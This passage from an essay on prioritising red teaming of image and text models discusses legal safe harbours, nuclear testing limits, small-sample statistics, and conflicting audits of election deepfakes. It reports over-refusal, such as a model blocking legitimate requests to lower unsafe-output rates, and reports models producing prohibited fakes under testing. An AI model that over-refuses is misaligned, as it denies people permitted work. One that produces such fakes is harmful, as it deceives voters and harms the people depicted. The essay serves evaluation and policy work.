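| Exception in state law | Protect testers from charges under that state's law | Federal law still applies |

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith computer security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Fear of prosecution had discouraged researchers from reporting flaws.

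Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM, for example, includes an exception for adversarial testing, but testers there could still face federal charges. A company that considered only state law might therefore think its staff were much safer than they are.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks every state to protect good-faith work against CSAM, including detection, reporting, safety research and red teaming. It also asks the federal government for clear protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming" in cooperation with the Justice Department. OpenAI made both requests in April, nine months after the Stanford report.

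The same document recommends that states make it clearly illegal to try to create CSAM with a prompt, even if the system blocks the request. This would help police stop an offender who tries repeatedly. But without a safe harbour, it could put a red teamer at greater risk, because she might face charges even if the safeguard she tested worked. A state that adopts such a rule should therefore settle the legal position of testers at the same time.

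OpenAI proposes that protection should not cover "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". Creating the image is unlawful without the safe harbour, so a court could read "unlawful" as excluding the testing that the law was supposed to protect. A statute would have to specify which acts it permits, such as generating an image under supervision, and which remain crimes, such as sharing it outside the team.

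The main worry is that an offender could pose as a safety researcher to make or collect abuse images. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. An outsider who claimed after his arrest to be a red teamer would have no defence. But the limit would also exclude independent academics unless a company agreed to hire them, so developers would control who examines their products. An employee could abuse the protection too, so a contract alone isn't enough. The UK's conditions and power to withdraw authorisation address that risk better.

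A safe harbour also faces political opposition. Pfefferkorn has heard the argument in Congress that reducing the legal risk of red teaming would only help large technology companies, which deserve punishment instead. OpenAI and the Tech Coalition's members would benefit, but tens of millions of people use these companies' models, and a developer that can't check its safeguards can't reliably fix them. The case for a narrow safe harbour is strong if the law limits who can test, where they keep the results and when they must delete them.

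After the Grok case, the Senate unanimously passed one sexual exploitation bill, the DEFIANCE Act, in January 2026. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* in early February that the bill was before the House. It is meant to strengthen accountability for sexual exploitation with AI, which is a different problem from Pfefferkorn's.

### Laws that move harms up the list

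Laws can also give developers a reason to test for a harm sooner. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the UK Act has made it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think its maker intended it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and company directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence.

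A defendant has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images of someone without consent. Records of red teaming would be useful evidence of this, especially if they show that the company fixed what its testers found. A company that offers photo editing in the UK therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to test whether its tool can forge nudes before launch. It can lawfully do so with adults who have agreed to take part, but not with children, because they can't consent.

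Section 100 requires platforms to have systems designed to take down reported intimate images within 48 hours, along with any copies they identify as the same or substantially the same. Testers should check whether the system recognises a cropped or brightened copy. They can use an ordinary portrait for this, since they are only testing the matching.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI forgeries. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the crime is publishing the images, the Act affects a social network more than a private image generator.

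In the EU, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and CSAM apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A developer selling an image generator there should treat both as compulsory red-teaming subjects, whatever they score under its own selection rule.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) affects text models more than image generators. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They have to assess manipulation even if they don't track it as a severe risk in their own frameworks. OpenAI, for example, doesn't track it as one for GPT-6.2.

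In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined how German criminal law could apply to the people behind a model when a user deliberately makes CSAM with it. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars led the analysis. They concluded that an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative could be liable for supporting the user's crime. A company itself can't be criminally liable in Germany.

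Liability depends mainly on intent, but the quality of the model's content moderation can affect the assessment. This encourages developers to build and test safeguards. It may also make some of them nervous about testing, since a manager who releases a model with a known weakness could find it harder to deny having accepted the risk. The sensible response is to test anyway, then repair any weakness found or delay the release.

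The UK may impose more duties. Section 248 of the Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services that generate illegal content. This could allow Ofcom to investigate how people make images in the standalone Grok service, which a gap in the law had prevented. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already presented draft regulations.

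A planner can set aside a minimum number of hours for these duties in every country where the company sells the product, as for catastrophic domains. Legal duties shouldn't replace the scores, because lawmakers have acted much faster on forged nudes than on some other harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Nuclear weapons information

A red teamer can ask a text model how a nuclear weapon works, but she may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct, because US law restricts much of the information about weapons design to people with government clearance. CSAM presents almost the opposite problem, since she would recognise it immediately but can't lawfully try to make it.

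Even grading the answers is sensitive. A government physicist who told an uncleared tester that one of the model's answers was right could be confirming a secret. A developer therefore can't simply hire a retired weapons designer to grade the transcripts.

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested the model's nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information, so it could not assess some steps in developing a weapon. OpenAI said a full assessment would require working with the US Department of Energy.

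Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Government specialists assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes the classifier the two then built to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The specialists could tell Anthropic what to look for without revealing the secrets behind that knowledge.

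A developer can still test on its own whether the model refuses obvious requests for help with a weapon, whether it answers ordinary questions about nuclear medicine, and how well it knows the published science. Only cleared specialists can judge whether the model has pieced together information that isn't public. Since the developer can't replace these specialists if they are busy, it should arrange their part of the testing well before the planned release date.

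## How to tell whether the priorities were right

Suppose testers find 40 failures in one harm domain and two in another. The first domain may be more dangerous, or the testers may have spent ten times as long on it. They may also have used prompts there that were harder to resist, or counted mild failures they would have ignored elsewhere. A domain that nobody tested will have no recorded failures. A planner can't compare domains without knowing how many attempts the testers made, how hard those attempts were to resist, how severe each failure was and what was in scope.

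Counts of blocked requests have a similar problem. Greene et al. (2025) report that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the people on the two main parties' tickets in the month before the 2024 US election. The number is useful for scoring exposure because it shows that many people wanted such pictures. But it doesn't include the requests that succeeded, so the safeguards could have stopped nearly all the requests or only half.

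A failure rate also needs a comparison. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A team that saw only the chatbots' score might have spent months on them when the summaries needed more attention.

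### Failures and refusals together

A developer can reduce its model's unsafe-output rate to zero by making the model refuse every request. To measure over-refusal, it has to run a second set of requests that its rules permit and count how many the safeguards block.

NewsGuard's yearly tests of chatbots show how much the refusal rate can change the meaning of the rate of false replies. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that in August 2025 the ten largest chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of cases, twice as often as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If about 17.5% of all replies in 2024 were false, that was about 25% of the questions the chatbots actually answered. The false share of their answers therefore rose from roughly 25% to 35%, but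 much of the doubling came from answering questions they had previously declined.

The Images 2.5 card has no over-refusal figure, although OpenAI published one for 4o image generation. Its results on hostile prompts give a hint. On the same prompts, the share that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst, while the share of blocked requests fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. OpenAI found both changes statistically significant. Sunburst therefore seems to block less without letting more prohibited pictures through. But the card doesn't show how often the system refuses requests that aren't hostile, such as one from a history teacher who wants a propaganda poster for a lesson.

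### What a small sample can show

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category of the Images 2.5 test, but readers can partly infer it from the percentages. Images 2.0 failed on 2.56% of the extremism prompts, which is one in 39, and the other extremism percentages also match whole numbers out of 39. The political figures fit 282 prompts, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and three for Images 2.0. These are the smallest totals that fit, and the real ones could be multiples of them, such as 78 and 564.

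Sunburst had no failures on extremism, and a reader might conclude that the problem is solved. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 39 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 7.4%. A system that failed on one in 14 similar prompts would still pass this test without a failure about one time in 18. If the real total was 78 prompts, the limit falls to about 3.8%. For the political prompts, one failure in 282 gives a limit of about 1.7%, so those results are more reassuring even though they include a failure.

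The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain several versions of the same idea. If the 39 extremism prompts were 13 ideas, each worded three ways, the result would be closer to 13 independent attempts, and the upper limit would be about 21%. A team can learn more from its test by adding new ideas rather than more wordings.

Small numbers of failures also make improvement hard to prove. OpenAI gave the same prompts to the old and new models and compared them with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models' results differ. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least six prompts change in one direction, even if none change in the other. Images 2.0 apparently failed only one extremism prompt, so even a perfect successor couldn't have shown a significant improvement. The same is true of the sexual category,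 where the percentages fit 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0, two for Flare and one for Sunburst.

EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that in autumn 2026, newer OpenAI and Google image models failed nudity tests by the security company White Circle more often than their predecessors. The apparent improvement in OpenAI's own sexual category amounts to two or three pictures, so it would be a poor reason to move testers away from sexual content.

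### One failure in 282 and 16 in 20

In October 2026, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for false, incriminating pictures of 20 candidates for the US Congress, ten from each main party. OpenAI's rules prohibited the requests, but the system fulfilled 16 of them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One picture showed a Senate candidate at a party with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met.

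NewsGuard's failure rate of 80% is more than 200 times the 0.35% that OpenAI reported for political prompts. Chance can't explain the gap, even though NewsGuard made only 20 requests. The 95% interval around its result runs from about 58% to 92%, while the interval around OpenAI's one failure in 282 ends at about 2%. These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts are drawn from the same pool. NewsGuard and OpenAI drew from different pools and may have defined failure differently.

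The category definitions are part of the explanation. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "other", so many of NewsGuard's requests might not have counted as political. Sunburst's failure rate for "other" was 1.64%, still far below 80%, but that category also includes religious figures, satire and jailbreaks. If requests like NewsGuard's had failed 80% of the time in OpenAI's test, they could have made up at most about 2% of the category, because a larger share would have pushed the total above 1.64%. Either OpenAI's test included very few such requests, or the system did much better on them than it did in NewsGuard's test.

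The wording of the requests may also matter. OpenAI designed its prompts to be challenging, and an elaborate request may be more likely to trigger a safeguard than a plain one. In the 4o tests, the system was least reliable at preventing prohibited pictures when the prompts were closest to ordinary use. According to Infobae, NewsGuard's requests were direct and named the politicians.

OpenAI and NewsGuard also judged the pictures differently. OpenAI used automated labels, which may contain errors. An automated grader will probably pass a picture of a woman and a man at a party unless it can identify both people and has information that the meeting never happened. NewsGuard's staff chose the false claims themselves, so they already knew the claims were false. The automated grader passed the pictures that the system produced for about 255 of OpenAI's 282 political prompts. If a fact-checker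 rejected one in ten of these pictures, Sunburst's political failure rate would rise from 0.35% to nearly 10%.

The two organisations may also have tested different safeguards, since OpenAI published its results on 8 September and can change a filter at any time.

Both results may be correct. OpenAI measured how often a large, mixed set of hostile prompts led to output its grader recognised as prohibited, which helps engineers compare versions of the whole system. NewsGuard measured whether someone could get a damaging fake of a candidate by asking for one. Its result is more relevant to a candidate two weeks before an election, although it doesn't show how many such pictures people make. NewsGuard's format can also produce low failure rates. In an earlier NewsGuard test with 20 prompts based on false news stories, OpenAI's DALL-E produced misleading images for only two, while xAI's Grok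 did so for 16.

OpenAI responded to the October audit by saying that it prohibits election interference and takes action against users who attempt it. Suspending an account can stop a user from making more fakes, but it doesn't retrieve the ones already made.

### The Brennan Center's tests and the cartoon rule

The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, also tested election fakes and got a very different result for ChatGPT in the same month. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study, which Ahmed and his colleagues ran between February and August. They first put false claims about elections to six chatbots in text, and all six consistently declined to endorse them. When they asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio, every tool produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing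 ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. A company that judged its election safeguards by the text results alone would have missed these failures.

In October the researchers repeated the spring image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, apparently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now consistently drew cartoons when asked for scenes of election fraud. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. A team that stops testing a domain after a model passes therefore won't know if a later version fails.

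Under a rule described in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now responds to requests for scenes of election interference, or scenes that may discourage voting, with stylised illustrations instead of realistic pictures. The aim is to leave room for social commentary while making people less likely to mistake an invented scene for documentary evidence. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), a reporter tried twice to get a realistic picture of ballot stuffing and received an illustration both times. French trials reported in Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* had mixed results: police blocking a polling station came out as a drawing, but a ballot-stuffing scene in a town hall eventually came out as a realistic picture.

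The rule also helps explain why ChatGPT did well in one October test and badly in another. A picture of a candidate at a party with a sex offender shows no election interference, so the rule may not apply to it. Infobae also reports that the Brennan Center tested the standard version of ChatGPT, while NewsGuard tested OpenAI's newest generator with requests about real people.

Two years earlier the pattern was the reverse. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested four image tools in 2024, ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every request for pictures of candidates, as Reuters' *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation* reports. Together, the tools produced misleading images in 41% of tests, and they were weakest on scenes of election fraud. Midjourney did worst, producing such images in 65% of its tests, although its guidelines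 prohibited using images to influence elections, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024). Since then OpenAI has allowed pictures of adult public figures and added protection for fraud scenes. A team that ran only its tests for the 2024 failures would now see excellent results, because those tests cover fraud scenes and not candidates.

Testers have to decide in advance how to score a cartoon. A cartoon of ballot stuffing counts as safe if the harm being tested is that a picture passes for a photograph. But if the concern is that voters will believe a false claim, a cartoon with the wrong polling date is a failure, and OpenAI's policies also prohibit it. A film-maker who wants a realistic fraud scene for a storyboard might count the ballot-stuffing cartoon as over-refusal.

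### How findings change the plan

When testers find a failure, the team should turn it into a test it can run on every later version. Testers record the request, any uploaded picture, the settings and the reason the output was harmful. They also write variations of the request, and a permitted request on the same subject to check whether a fix causes over-refusal. The team should hide some of the variations from the engineers fixing the failure. Otherwise the engineers may fix only the exact wording that failed, and the test will keep passing while similar requests still produce harmful output.

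A fixed set of tests gradually becomes easier to pass because the developer keeps repairing the failures it reveals. Real use is the best source of new tests. OpenAI says it studied how harms occur in its products before it changed its evaluation of image safety. For text models, Ahmed gives the example of OpenAI's October report that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for real publications. A red teamer who looked at one of these stories might have seen only an ordinary article. To test for this harm, a team would have to simulate the whole operation, including the false identities.

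Outsiders can also find problems that a company missed, but only helps if someone at the company reads their reports. In May the security company Mindgard told OpenAI that ChatGPT could produce violent and sexualised images in response to an innocent-looking instruction. Mindgard received only an automated reply, according to the BBC's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI took more action after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers could still get worrying images. A company could set aside some testing hours each month for outside reports, so that serious ones are investigated before the next campaign and without a journalist having to step in.

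Teams should be slow to lower a harm's exposure score just because few users have reported it, since much of the harm may be hidden. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* points out that forged nudes of real people often circulate in private messages or closed online storage, where they are hard to find.

When a serious harm does appear after release, the team can compare it with its testing records to find out what went wrong:

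| What the records show | What to change |
|---|---|
| The harm was not on the list | The list, and who helps to write it |
| It was on the list but received little time | The scores or the minimum hours |
| Testers spent time on it but did not find it | The prompts, the testers or the way they judged outputs |
| Testers found it and the company released the product anyway | The rules for delaying a release |

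This comparison keeps a team from blaming its priorities for every failure. OpenAI had identified more convincing political deepfakes of real people as a new danger of Images 2.5, so NewsGuard's finding doesn't show that the company overlooked the harm. The company may have spent too little time on it, its grader may have passed the pictures, or it may have accepted the risk. OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell which.

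The team can then use the scoring rule to reallocate hours. In the earlier example, a public photo editor had 400 hours of testing, with 128 spent on fake news pictures. Suppose fact-checkers discover that the automated grader has been passing misleading pictures. The team knows less about this domain than it thought, so it raises the uncertainty score from 2 to 3. The weight rises from 32 to 48, and the domain's share increases to about 166 hours. Sexual images fall from 200 hours to about 172, biology from 40 to about 34, and stereotypes from 32 to about 28. If biology has a guaranteed minimum of 40 hours, the team has to take the hours needed to reach it from the other three domains.

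Testers don't always need to keep searching after they confirm a failure. Once they have shown that a generator makes compromising pictures of candidates on request, another 50 examples add little. Engineers should repair the fault first, and the testers can then check whether the repair works.

### "Security theater" and public participation

A team can correct its plan like this only if it wrote down what it was looking for. Feffer and colleagues found that many published exercises were unclear about this. They studied six, all on text models: Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, Google DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises differed in their goals, threat models, testers and reporting. If "red teaming" can refer to any of these exercises, a company can truthfully claim to have done it without testing for the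 harm that worries the public.

"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" mainly criticises vague promises to deal with every risk through red teaming, and accepts that a company may use it effectively behind closed doors. But it also found that testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and that more complex risks could go untested. A large number of failures in one domain may therefore be a sign that testers chose the harms that were easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises it examined led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One of these released 38,961 attacks for others to use, while some developers withheld details that they considered "too sensitive".

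Developers have made arguments that answer parts of this criticism, though not in direct reply to it. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, and the Images 2.5 card both acknowledge the limits of red teaming and don't treat it as proof of safety. Developers also rely on other protections, such as monitoring and suspending accounts. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a full record of successful attacks on biological safeguards would help attackers.

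These arguments justify withholding the prompts, but not withholding the number of prompts or the reasons for choosing the domains. Reporting has also improved in some respects since the 2024 critique. The Images 2.5 card has results for nine categories, definitions of each outcome and a comparison with the previous version. It still doesn't explain why OpenAI chose those categories or what failure rate would have delayed the release.

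Feffer and colleagues also ask who besides developers should have a say in red teaming. One argument for including the public is that people often recognise harms to themselves that a company's staff would miss, such as the cartoon of the boy and the pig. Another is that some decisions aren't technical. Expertise in machine learning can't settle whether it is worth turning away one in five legitimate requests to halve the number of violent pictures. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, while the people in the pictures may not be its customers.

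But opening the testing to everyone has drawbacks. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the teams that concentrated on easy attacks were the crowdsourced ones. Members of the public also can't judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work, and they can't lawfully try to make CSAM. Snap reduced the focus on easy attacks by paying its testers for specific harmful pictures, but this discouraged them from looking for anything else.

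The public may be more useful in setting priorities than in hunting for failures. A developer could ask teachers, election officials and people depicted in forged images to rank the harms before testing starts and say which results should delay a launch. They could also judge a sample of the pictures that the automated grader passed. None of this requires them to attack the system, and experts could still decide how to test for biological weapons. The developer would have to publish the group's recommendations and explain why it rejected any of them, or the consultation could be only for show.

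### What a scope statement should contain

Feffer and colleagues' question bank is a good basis for a public statement of scope. It asks what version the testers examined, why they gave one vulnerability priority over others, what level of risk is acceptable, and who will see the results. Combined with the problems in the Images 2.5 and NewsGuard figures, it suggests that a developer should publish:

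- the model version, product, settings, languages and safeguards that it tested, with dates
- the harm domains and threat models it chose, who chose them and why
- the domains it left out, with the missing ability or other reason for each
- the hours, testers and expertise it gave to each domain, and how many testers came from outside the company
- the number of separate prompts in each domain, who or what wrote them, and how many attempts the testers made with each
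- its definition of a failure, and how often the judge disagreed with human experts
- the unsafe-output rate and over-refusal rate for each domain, with their uncertainty
- the results that would have delayed the release, set before testing began, and what the company did about the failures it found
- the domains in which the law restricted direct testing and the company used substitutes, as the Tech Coalition advises for CSAM
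- what it has withheld, and what change to the product will lead to a new test

The Images 2.5 card meets some of these requirements. It names the models, describes the safeguards and defines a failure. It omits the number of prompts in each category, over-refusal, the grader's error rate and the division of testers' time. OpenAI could add all four without revealing any prompts. If it also reported compromising pictures of real people separately from religious satire and jailbreaks, readers could compare its result with NewsGuard's.
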